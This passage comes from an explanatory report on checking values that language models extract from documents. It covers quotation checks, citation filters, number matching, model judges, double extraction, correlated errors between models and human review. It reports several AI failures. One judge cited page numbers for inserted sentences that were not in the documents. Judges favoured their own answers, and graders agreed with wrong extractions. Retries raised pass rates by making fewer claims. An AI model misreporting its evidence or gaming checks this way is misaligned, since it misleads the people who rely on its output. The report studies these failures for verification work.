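Every quotation should have matched its source when the row entered the database, so a later search should have found them all. But when Wang repeated the search over the 5,427,588 stored rows with a quotation, only 90.12% matched. Wang attributes the failures to two problems with the second search:

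- **It covered too little text.** Some quotations came from a "quick card", a set of separate fields with details such as a species' legal protection, but the search covered only the main text. One trait, a species' status under the CITES treaty on wildlife trade, accounted for 198,840 of the 536,231 failures. Without it, the match rate was 93.49%.
- **It mishandled quotation marks.** The database stored the text as JSON, which puts a backslash before each double quotation mark. A passage containing such a mark therefore no longer matched.

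These explanations are plausible but incomplete. About 246,000 rows cite the quick card. Even if all of them failed, another 290,000 failures would need a different explanation, and Wang does not count how many of those 290,000 contained quotation marks. The paper describes the original check as a search of the same main text, which should have rejected quotations from the quick card. Perhaps the original code searched more text than the paper describes.

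A further 62,293 stored rows have no quotation. The paper does not explain how they passed the check, but a search for an empty string would let them through. A company could avoid this uncertainty by saving the exact text that each check searched and rerunning the same code on the finished table.

Wang checked by hand whether the quotation in each of 100 stored rows supported its value, and found no errors. The lower bound on accuracy is 96.3%, so about 200,000 of the 5.49 million rows could still be wrong. Wang was the only rater, and the sample left out safety-critical traits such as toxicity. Another 50 rows on toxicity also passed, but that sample is even smaller.

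### Citations in Italian tax judgments

The Italian tax-court project provides better evidence on how many errors a check catches, because experts examined the values that its filter removed as well as those it kept. Piccioli and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to process 328,605 judgments for about $1,150. For each legal issue, the model listed the laws, rulings and legal principles on which the judge had relied. The filter then tried three ways of finding each law or ruling in the judgment:

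1. It removed capitals, spaces and punctuation from both texts and searched for the citation.
2. It used Linkoln, a program that recognises Italian legal citations, to convert them to standard identifiers. This allows an abbreviated citation to match a full one.
3. It searched for the citation's number, then for its year within 100 characters of the number.

A citation needed to pass only one of these tests. Principles such as proportionality have no number or year, so they had to appear both in the text and on a list of 182 recognised principles that two tax-law experts compiled.

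The experts checked 264 citations from 50 randomly chosen judgments, none of which they had used to compile the list.

| Citation | Removed by the filter | Kept by the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Genuine | 7 | 226 | 233 |

The filter cut the share of fabricated citations from 11.7% (31 of 264) to 0.9% (2 of 228), but it also removed 3% of the genuine ones. Because the sample is small, the true rate after filtering could be as high as 2.3%.

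Twelve of the 31 errors are not fabrications in the sense used here. In each, the model took a concept that did appear in the judgment and wrongly labelled it a legal principle. A text search would have accepted all 12, so the experts' list must have caught them. The filter caught 17 of the other 19, which is still a good result, but part of its overall success came from expert knowledge about one narrow kind of value.

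Both fabrications that escaped the filter were court rulings. Each had a number and year that appeared together in the judgment, but the model had named the wrong court. For example, if a judgment cites ruling 512/2019 of a regional tax court, the number-and-year test would accept "Supreme Court, 512/2019". The filter could also require the court's name to match, but then it might reject genuine citations that abbreviate the name. It can also miss a fabricated citation in an entry that contains several, because it removes the entry only if all of them fail.

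### Matching numbers

Code can reject a correct number because its format differs from the source's. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested strict number matching on narration rather than extraction. An optimisation program chose credit cards for a household, and a language model explained the choice and listed the numbers it had used. The code accepted a number only if exactly the same string appeared in the program's output, so it rejected 2400.0 when the output contained 2400.00.

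GPT-4o-mini made 388 number errors in 150 explanations by this standard, but the count includes harmless differences in format. In a small study, three human raters all accepted the figures in four items that the code rejected, mostly because of formatting. A pipeline that compared 510000 with "510,000" as strings would make the same mistake. Converting both to numbers first avoids it.

Shabih and colleagues, who built the solar-cell database, use a more flexible search. When the model extracts an efficiency of 21.3%, the code accepts it if the paper contains 21.3, 21.30, 21% or 0.213. A voltage of 0.548 volts can match "548" in a paper that reports millivolts. If none of a value's forms appears in the paper, the pipeline removes the value.

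This flexibility avoids many false rejections but makes chance matches more likely. A fabricated efficiency of 21.3% would pass if the paper mentioned another solar cell with 21%. The risk is greater for small whole numbers. If a long contract contains 40 different whole numbers between 1 and 99, a notice period invented at random from that range would match one of them about 40% of the time. Requiring a supporting passage for each number greatly reduces this risk.

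After a rejection, a pipeline can also send the error back to the model for another attempt. When Gupta tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of claims that passed all the checks rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the average number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67 because the model made fewer claims the second time. In extraction, such a retry might raise the pass rate partly by causing omissions, so a company would also need to count the correct values that remain.

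### Checks that need no quotation

Code can also compare values with reference lists or with one another, and check their arithmetic. These checks can catch misreadings that pass a quotation check because the wrong value appears in the document.

A registry is a list of valid entries. The company could compare each extracted supplier with its own list of suppliers, which would catch invented or misspelled names but not a real supplier attached to the wrong contract.

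Many identifiers end in a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits. For a 13-digit product barcode, code multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results. The sum must be divisible by 10. The number 5012345678900 gives a sum of 90, so it passes. If the model copies the 6 as an 8, the sum becomes 96 and the number fails.

The check digit in a barcode catches every single-digit error but misses some swaps of neighbouring digits, such as 16 for 61. An invented barcode passes the test one time in ten. International bank account numbers use a stronger test with two check digits, which a random number passes about one time in 97.

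**Totals.** Suppose the Harrow contract also lists four quarterly payments of 120,000 euros for the first year. They add up to 480,000, which would expose the misread price of 510,000. Code can make this comparison only if the schema includes the quarterly payments, so it can be worth extracting a redundant field to check another one.

Code can check whether related fields contradict each other, for example whether a contract's end date comes before its start date. Huang and colleagues plan a similar test for medical records. If the model reports a family history of prostate cancer, "prostate cancer" must also appear in its list of the family's cancers. These tests catch contradictions but miss errors that agree with each other, such as a start and end date that both come from an outdated contract.

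**Physical limits.** Shabih and colleagues use a formula that connects four measurements of a solar cell. Under standard lighting,

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor / 100,

with current density in milliamperes per square centimetre, voltage in volts and fill factor in per cent. (The fill factor measures how much of the theoretical product of current and voltage the cell can deliver.) The pipeline discards a record if the calculated and extracted efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

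Suppose a paper reports a solar cell with a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10, a fill factor of 80% and an efficiency of 21.1%. The formula gives 24.0 × 1.10 × 80 / 100 = 21.12%, so the record passes. If the model instead takes the voltage of the next solar cell in the table, 1.15, the result is 22.08% and the record fails. A text search would have accepted all four numbers because each appears in the paper.

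In the finished database, 99.6% of the model's records satisfied the formula, compared with 82.2% of older records entered by hand. The pipeline had already discarded model records that failed this test, but the manual records had not been filtered, so the difference does not show that the model was more accurate. Most of the model's remaining failures came from wrong information about the lighting, which the formula assumes to be standard.

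The formula can also reject correct records. Many of the manual entries were averages over several cells, which need not satisfy the formula. For example, take one cell with a current density of 20, a voltage of 1.0 and a fill factor of 70%, and another with 24, 1.2 and 80%. Their efficiencies are 14.0% and 23.04%, which average 18.52%. The formula gives 18.15% for the averaged measurements, so a correct record of the averages would fail.

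Fixed limits need similar care. The pipeline excludes cells with efficiencies of 27.5% or more to keep out other types of device, such as cells with two stacked light-absorbing layers. This limit could also exclude a future record-breaking cell of the right type, which might be the most interesting entry in the database.

Some errors, like the repeated $34 million in the VA contracts, appear only when code examines a whole column. A program can count repeated values or flag prices far outside a supplier's usual range. These tests cannot identify which values are wrong, so it makes sense to use them to choose records for review rather than delete cells automatically.

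### Pointing instead of generating

In a stricter design, the model never writes the value. It only points to a place in the document, and code copies the value from there. Code could first label every amount in the Harrow contract:

> The price is [A17] EUR 480,000 in the first contract year and [A18] EUR 510,000 from the second contract year.

The model outputs the label "A17" for the first-year price, and code looks up that label and stores 480000. Constrained decoding can restrict the output to null or labels that exist in the contract. The cell then cannot contain an amount that is not in the contract, and the model cannot miscopy a digit of the amount, an error that Wen and colleagues found even in leading models.

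Labels are safer than character positions because models count characters poorly. The labels should come from a closed list. Wang's model had to name the section of the encyclopedia entry that contained each quotation. It nearly always used one of eight standard names, but a small number of rows contained about 60 misspellings and other variants.

None of these projects tested pointing as a way to extract values, but Gupta's experiment provides indirect evidence about where it might fail. Each claim in the explanations had to cite a piece of evidence by its identifier. Before any retry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited a nonexistent identifier once in 150 explanations, and GPT-4o-mini did so six times. Citing the wrong kind of evidence was far more common. For instance, a comparison of two cards had to cite a record showing which card won in a spending category. Sonnet broke rules like this 985 times,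 accounting for nearly all of its rejected claims. Although the rules were strict and a claim could break one and still be true, the result suggests that models rarely point to something that does not exist but may often choose the wrong item.

If a contract specifies no penalty, a quotation check prevents the model from inventing one, such as one per cent a week. The model should then answer null, but it might instead quote another percentage in the contract, such as the interest on late payments. The check would accept this misreading because the quotation is genuine.

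Pointing also does not work directly for values that the document implies but never states. A contract that runs for three years from signature may not give an end date. The model can point to the signature date and the term, and code can add them, but a developer has to write that rule. The model also cannot select a value that the labelling code missed, such as an amount written as "half a million euros", so the cell will be empty or wrong.

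### What code misses

Checking values against their source cannot catch omissions, because an empty cell has no value or quotation to check. In the Italian project, two experts each reviewed 35 judgments and listed the citations relevant to each issue. The model had found only 70% of one expert's citations and 81% of the other's. In Wang's pipeline, the model abstained on 4.06 million cells. Wang treats this as appropriate caution, but both hand checks sampled only stored rows, so they cannot show how many of the abstentions were for traits the encyclopedia described.

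Code can find some omissions by searching for related words. If the notice period is null but the contract contains "days' written notice", the pipeline can flag the cell. This check would have caught the omission in the Harrow contract. It would also flag contracts where the phrase concerns something else, such as notice of a price change. It would miss the omission if the converter had lost the page containing the phrase.

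**Errors in the source.** A quotation check compares a value with a document but does not test whether the document is right. Another language model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote the encyclopedia text that Wang used. If that model wrongly wrote that a plant was harmless to cats, the extraction model could quote the sentence exactly and the check would accept it. Wang acknowledges this and leaves the accuracy of the encyclopedia to a separate paper.

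A quotation check would also have accepted the amounts that the DOGE script took from outdated contracts. Comparing those amounts with public databases could have exposed the errors.

A quotation can appear in the source without supporting the extracted value. The invented letter in Huang and colleagues' protocol says that the patient has "no history of cardiovascular disease". If a model wrongly returned "true" and cited only "history of cardiovascular disease", the protocol's check would accept the value, because it tests only whether the quotation appears in the letter.

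Piccioli and colleagues' results suggest that relevance problems are common. After the filter removed nearly all the fabricated citations, each expert still judged about a quarter of the remaining ones irrelevant to the issue the model had assigned them to. Most of these did appear in the judgment, so the filter had worked as designed. The model also explained why the judge had cited some of the sources, and the experts found about 20% of those explanations unfaithful to the judgment.

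Developers can write rules for some of these cases. Code could reject a quotation if the word before it is "no", or accept a first-year price only if the passage mentions the first year. But the first rule would miss a letter saying that the patient "denies any heart trouble", and the second would wrongly reject a price for "the initial twelve months". Each field needs its own rules, and no list will cover every wording. Judging whether a passage supports a value often requires understanding the language, which is the main reason for using a second model.

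## Checking with a second model or a repeated run

If a model returns 510,000 euros as Harrow's first-year price and cites "EUR 510,000 from the second contract year", a quotation check accepts the value, because both the words and the number are in the contract. Anyone who reads the passage can see that the price is for the wrong year. People who hold the third view therefore want a second reader for every value, and with 2.5 million cells, that reader has to be a language model.

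### The case for a second reader

A model judge is a language model that assesses another model's output or its own. It needs only a description of the field, not a separate rule for every wording a document might use.

Judging an answer may also be easier than finding one. An extractor has to find the price in a long contract, while a judge only has to decide whether a proposed price is right. Han and Jalagam (2025) give this explanation for their results at Box, a document-storage company, in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*.

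Medical researchers often use a similar check, in which two people extract the same data separately and then resolve the differences. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates of 15% to over 40% for single reviewers, and notes that double extraction reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

### Three procedures

A model judge checks one cell at a time:

1. Code sends the judge the field's definition, the proposed value and the source, which can be the whole contract or just the passage the extractor cited.
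2. The judge answers "supported", "contradicted" or "not found" and gives a reason.
3. Code accepts the supported values. It flags the others or returns them to the extractor for correction.

Sending the judge only the cited passage is cheaper, but the judge then misses omissions, as a quotation check does. It can detect that Harrow's notice period is missing from the extracted data only if it receives the whole contract.

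In double extraction, two models each fill in the record without seeing the other's answers. Code converts the values to a common format, so that "90" matches "ninety days", and compares the records cell by cell. It accepts matching values and flags the rest. This can catch an omission if one model returns 90 and the other returns null.

The two extractions have to be separate. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), which extracts the criteria for admitting patients to clinical trials, runs its two extractors through separate connections with no shared context. Both have to use the same field names so that code can compare their answers, but one is told to stick to the exact wording and the other to infer limits that the text only implies. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* instead gives GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the same prompt. This is simpler, but an ambiguous instruction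 could mislead both models in the same way.

Repeated runs need only one model. It receives the same prompt several times, and its answers can vary because it chooses tokens partly at random. If it returns a price of 510,000 in three runs and 480,000 in two, the disagreement shows that the price is uncertain. Code then either accepts a value only if all the runs agree or takes the most common one.

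### How well judges check extracted values

Han and Jalagam tested a judge, which they call a grader, on a public set of contracts that legal experts had labelled. The judge received the contract text, the list of fields and the extractor's values. It scored each value and replaced those it marked as wrong.

| Share of fields that match | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor and reference | 73.3% | 61.1% |
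| Grader and reference | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Grader and extractor | 86.3% | 78.4% |

The grader improved the results, especially in hard cases. But it agreed with the extractor on 86.3% of fields, though the extractor was right on only 73.3%. If each field is either right or wrong, the grader must have accepted errors in at least 13% of fields, or about half of the extractor's errors. A company that used the grader's agreement to measure accuracy would report 86% accuracy instead of 73%.

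The grader also benefited from a second reading of the contract, so the experiment does not show that judging a value is easier than finding one. Han and Jalagam did give the extractor another attempt at the fields it had failed to fill, showing it the values it had already found. This raised the F1 score only from 0.80 to 0.81 for one model and from 0.82 to 0.84 for another.

*Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) reports a more favourable result for documents on testing network switches. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between the model judge and human evaluators was 0.72 to 0.80, and only two of their disagreements were real errors that the judge had missed.

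Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*. They planted 39 errors in data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and urban planning, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the data with the documents. It caught two of the errors: one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random sentences inserted into the table.

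The researchers had also swapped two columns and moved entries between rows, which put the wrong text in 40 cells. The model missed all 40 and cited page numbers in support of the wrong text. It also gave page numbers for two of the inserted sentences, which were not in the documents. Its corrections to the original data were not very reliable either. Before the researchers planted any errors, it proposed 15 changes to the citation details, and they considered four of these potentially useful.

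This result may differ from the others because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and had to check many fields from five PDFs in a single request, a workload similar to the one under which Parekh and colleagues' model invented findings. A newer model that checked one cell at a time might do much better. Still, a publication date is an easy value to check. The model also gave page numbers confidently, which means that a judge's explanation is weak evidence that it consulted the source, though code could test any quotation the judge provides.

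### Judging claims about heart disease

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined a judge's decisions in more detail. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European treatment guidelines from memory. The pipeline split each answer into claims, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with up to five passages from the guidelines. The researchers did this three times with each of four retrieval methods.

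In a follow-up check of all 606 claims that the judge had initially rejected, only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were consistent with the guidelines, so the judge was wrong to reject them. The remaining 87 agreed with another source or a different version of the guidelines.

A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors that the researchers confirmed, depending on the retrieval method. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Both ranges are probably higher than the share of all errors that a judge finds, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run had flagged.

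The benefit of repetition is also uncertain. Each run appears to have started with a newly generated answer, so an error that a run "missed" may not have been in that run's answer. Running a judge repeatedly on a finished table, where the errors stay the same, could help less.

To look for errors the judge had missed, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. GPT-5.4, now acting as a second judge, had disputed 11 of the 100.

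| Accepted claims | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second judge | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |
| Not disputed | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |

The true error rate among disputed claims could be anywhere from about 10% to 57%, because there were only 11 of them. Even so, the second judge's disagreement helped show where the errors were. After weighting the two groups, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong.

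The five surviving errors were all small deviations. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another made a recommendation one grade too strong. The physician found no invented content among the accepted claims. This suggests that a judge may also miss misreadings like Harrow's price, which are close to the truth.

The pipeline used GPT-5.4 to rewrite rejected claims, which sometimes made them worse. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors among claims that the judge still rejected in the final answers. Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained genuine errors, but this counts only errors the judge was still flagging. The physician's sample implies roughly 450 more errors among the 14,274 claims that the judge initially accepted, although the estimate ranges from 95 to 963.

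The study concerns question answering, so its error rates do not carry over to contracts. GPT-5.4 answered without a source, whereas an extractor has one. The judge's task is much closer to checking a cell, because the judge compares one statement with a short text. A judge used in extraction will therefore probably also reject some correct values and miss some that are slightly wrong. A company should have the judge flag cells for review rather than overwrite them automatically.

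### Judges that cannot see the right answer

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how badly judges can perform without the necessary evidence. Gurram tested agents that look up information with software tools such as a weather service. In some runs, Gurram changed one detail of the agent's first request, such as replacing London with Manchester, and compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task, giving 1,085 pairs.

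A deterministic validator recomputed the correct result and compared it with the agent's actions and answer. Three model judges also assessed the answers and decided by majority vote.

| Assessed by | Wrong, unaltered runs | Wrong, altered runs | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 |
| Three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | 2.5 |

The judges detected only about a ninth of the effect. Their reference texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", described the task but did not give the temperature, so the judges could not tell whether the agent had reported it correctly. People did no better with the same references. When the majority of three human annotators disagreed with the validator, the recomputed results supported the validator in 16 of 18 cases and the annotators in none.

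This is strong evidence against a judge that sees only "Notice period: 90 days" and must decide whether it looks right, but weak evidence against one that can read the contract.

The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. Across 17 combinations of prompt and judge, agreement with the human annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.72. A company should therefore test its exact prompt on cells with known answers, including some planted errors.

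### What repeated runs detect

Repeating an extraction detects errors that change from run to run. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) tested how well this separates correct from incorrect values in financial documents. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence signals from the model itself scored between 0.54 and 0.74, and agreement between repeated runs was no better than a signal from a single call. Many of the errors were systematic, with the model returning the same wrong value each time.

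Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, found similarly consistent errors. They ran gpt-5.6-terra twice on 200 descriptions of drink-driving and similar offences from Slovak court judgments. The table gives kappa for four of the fields.

| Field | Between the two runs | Between the model and the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Type of road | 0.88 | 0.69 |
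| Licence status | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Reason for the police check | 0.67 | 0.12 |

For licence status, the model had to decide whether a driver had a valid licence when the judgment mentioned no problem with it. A model that always makes the same assumption will give the same answer on repeated runs, even if the researchers wanted a different assumption. The reason for the check was ambiguous even to human annotators, who disagreed about whether to count erratic driving as a traffic violation or as a sign of intoxication.

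A better definition can settle such questions, but more runs cannot. After legal researchers revised the instructions, the share of correct values rose from 52% to 70%, although the reference answers also changed.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Using two different models should help with systematic errors, provided that the models have different ones. Suppose each of two extractors gets 2% of cells wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

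0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

or 0.04% of cells. If half of each model's errors coincide with the other's, both are wrong in 1% of cells, which is 25 times as many. For the company's 2.5 million cells, this gives:

| | Both models wrong | Only one model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1,000 cells | 98,000 cells |
| Half of the errors coincide | 25,000 cells | 50,000 cells |

A cell in which only one model is wrong causes a disagreement, so the pipeline flags it. A cell in which both are wrong stays silent if they return the same value. (If they return different wrong values, the pipeline flags it too.)

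The models that share more errors look better because they disagree about half as often. The disagreement rate alone therefore doesn't measure how many errors remain. If two models disagree on 2% of cells, each could be wrong on about 1% and share almost no errors, or each could be wrong on 5% and give the same wrong value on 4%.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In the first set, which covered 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, which covered 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate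 models, even from different companies. This suggests that replacing both extractors with better ones may increase the proportion of their errors that are shared.

Votes among many models have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not reveal which one.

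Choosing dissimilar models seems to reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, adjusting for wrong options that most models tend to choose. They measured the similarity of two models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' writing. The shared-error score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even dissimilar models failed together more often than expected by chance.

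These are multiple-choice exam questions, whereas a price field can hold so many values that two extractors are unlikely to invent the same wrong one by chance. But the contract can contain a plausible wrong value, such as the 510,000 in Harrow's. Two models therefore seem more likely to share a misreading than a copying error, though none of these studies tested this.

There is less evidence from extraction, but it is more encouraging. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes extracting the same data with two older models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Values were 94% accurate where the models agreed, compared with about 80% for single models, and the hallucination rate fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. That is a large improvement, but the 6% error rate in the accepted cells is still twelve times the company's target.

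When two models agree, some of the gain in accuracy can come from the stronger model alone. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro agreed on 257 of 321 medical exam questions and got 94.9% of those right, which was not significantly better than DeepSeek-R1's score on the whole exam.

### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge might also score its own output or that of related models too highly. This is difficult to measure, because the answers may deserve their high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each judge's scores with separate gold judgments of quality.

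*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a similar comparison for medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, rated its own more highly than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges probably favoured the kind of answer they would write themselves.

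Evidence is mixed on whether models favour other models in their family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of twelve pairings among Qwen-based models showed a preference for the related model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but that Llama and Mistral models did not favour their families. Gurram found no preference for models from the same vendor.

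Most of this research concerns longer answers, where style can influence the judge. Style matters little in a price or a date, so shared mistakes are probably the greater danger in extraction. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

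Two related judges can share many errors. In Masimov and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 received the same prompt and passages as GPT-4.1-mini and repeated 113 of the smaller model's 235 false rejections. Both models are from OpenAI, and the study did not include a judge from another company for comparison.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two readings is good evidence of accuracy when a mistake in one would be unlikely to recur in the other. A random copying error is unlikely to recur, so even a second run of the same model can expose it. To expose systematic errors, the readings have to differ more. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes reading each invoice twice with methods chosen to fail in different ways, then combining their agreement with other signals such as image quality. The company could similarly have one model read the converted text of a contract and another read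 images of its pages.

Agreement between two models or two runs means much less when both read the same faulty source. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) extracted facts such as the names of hacking groups from reports on cyberattacks. Adding one sentence with a false attribution reversed the model's confident judgments in at least 95.6% of 45 test cases, and a second check by the same model or another model did not solve the problem. Two models would likewise agree on the price in an outdated version of the Harrow contract.

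Empty cells can make agreement look stronger than it is. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) reports that two models' extractions from 30 materials-science papers were 88.76% alike, and treats this as a sign of robust results. Cells that both models left empty count as matches, even if both missed a value stated in the source paper.

The company can measure how often its own two models make the same error by checking a random sample of the cells on which they agree, including empty ones, against the contracts. As in an ordinary audit, finding no errors in 600 cells would support a claim that fewer than 0.5% of the agreed cells are wrong. The 88.76% similarity score can't support that claim because it doesn't show how many of the matching values were right.

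## Human review and statistical correction

A better prompt, a text search and a second model can all fail to catch the same wrong price. People who hold the fourth view therefore plan for errors that the software will miss. They decide which cells a person must check, and they correct the totals and averages that depend on the unchecked cells.

### The case for people and statistics

Human reviewers can check the cells where an error would do the most harm. For example, a wrong name on a watchlist can cause a bank to turn away an innocent customer, while a wrong notice period in an expired contract may never matter.

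Many uses of a table don't require every cell to be right. A finance director who wants to know total spending can have a few hundred contracts checked and use the errors found to correct the total, even if thousands of prices remain wrong. The correction works whatever caused the errors, because it only requires measuring their size.

### Reviewing every value

OpenSanctions maintains an open database of sanctions targets and other persons of interest, which investigators use to screen customers. It uses language models to extract names and personal details from sources such as regulators' press releases. Analysts see each source next to the extracted data and make corrections before accepting it. OpenSanctions, in *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction*, explains that an error could hide a sanctioned person or label the wrong one as a risk. It lists several kinds:

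- The model drops part of a name, such as "jr".
- It misses an alias, such as the name under which a company does business.
- It enters "An unnamed individual" as a name, although the prompt tells it to leave out unnamed people.
- It invents a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship.

A text search would catch only the invented details, because the other errors are omissions or use words that appear in the source. OpenSanctions does not publish an error rate, but some of its datasets need a handful of corrections and others need hundreds.

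*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) measured what reviewers gain from a model's suggestions when rebuilding part of a hospital research database at Mount Sinai in New York. A typical patient had about 270 clinical notes. MedGemma 3, an open model from Google, extracted each value with a quotation, which the review software highlighted in the original note. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each completed records for 20 patients, ten by hand and ten by correcting the model's suggestions.

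| | By hand | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Values that matched the reference | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |

The model alone matched 69.3% of the reference values in a separate test. The fields in that test were somewhat different, but the result suggests that reviewers working with the model did better than either did alone. The gains were greatest for facts scattered across several notes. Neuse and colleagues suggest that a person reading hundreds of notes may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention, whereas the software takes the reviewer straight to the evidence.

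The study had only four reviewers, and a single clinician produced the reference answers. The comparison left out fields with fewer than four entries. When the model missed a value, the software did not alert the reviewer, so review could not correct the omission. Even with suggestions, 11% of the values were wrong, far above the company's 0.5% target.

A larger study found a smaller gain in accuracy. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting 9,341 items from 63 medical studies. When people checked Claude's answers, 9.0% of the items were wrong, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work. The rates of major errors were 2.5% and 2.7%, and omissions were the most frequent error with either method. Checking Claude's answers took a median of 41 minutes less per study than extracting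 the data by hand. The Claude versions date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models might make fewer errors.

Full review can also reveal a fault that code could fix. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), researchers checked records that a model had drafted from papers and changed at least one field in 31 of the first 68. In a later batch, all 19 wrong values were in the same field, which the pipeline had filled with the default "mixed". Correcting a default like this makes more sense than continuing to check its results by hand.

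### Why reviewers accept wrong values

Reviewers miss errors even when the source is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports and asked them to decide whether the value suggested for each table was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions but presented them as AI-generated.

| Error in the suggestion | Share of reviewers who caught it |
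|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Value that broke a rule in the instructions | 31% |

Harrow's price of 510,000 euros is a wrong-year error, so by these figures nearly one reviewer in four would accept it. Reviewers also rejected correct values. In one table, only 21% of participants recognized that the suggestion was right. Confirming it required knowledge of two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

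People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Requiring some participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A company that mainly wants to catch errors could let reviewers reject a value with one click and have someone else find the correct one.

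These catch rates come from online workers and a handful of tables. The study also had no group without suggestions, so it cannot separate the influence of a suggestion from the difficulty of the table. Reviewers might do worse in a real archive, because wrong values are much rarer there than in the experiment, where four of the last seven suggestions were wrong.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared people with and without model suggestions, using 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions made annotators more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Grading the model against these labels raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The influence is probably weaker for a price or a date, but an auditor who sees the model's answer first may still report an error rate that is too low.

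The obvious remedy is to hide the suggestion at first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted all the data, GPT-4 checked their work, and a person settled any disagreements. Extracting everything by hand gives up the time saved by automation, so this method suits an audit of a few hundred contracts better than an archive of 100,000.

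### Setting a threshold for review

Even at 3.6 minutes per contract, reviewing the whole archive would take 6,000 hours. In selective review, each cell gets a score for how likely it is to be wrong, and people check only the cells that score above a threshold. The score might combine a failed quotation check, a poor scan and disagreement between two models.

A calibration set shows where to put the threshold. It contains cells that people have already compared with the source, so the company knows which are wrong. Suppose it includes 99 wrong cells and the company wants to catch 90% of errors:

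1. Code sorts the 99 wrong cells by score, from least to most suspicious.
2. It sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so that 90 of the 99 are at or above it.
3. It flags every cell in the archive that scores at or above the threshold.

A new error is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions around the 99 known ones: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. Ninety of those positions are above the threshold, so the method catches at least 90% of new errors on average. This holds only if the new errors resemble those in the calibration set.

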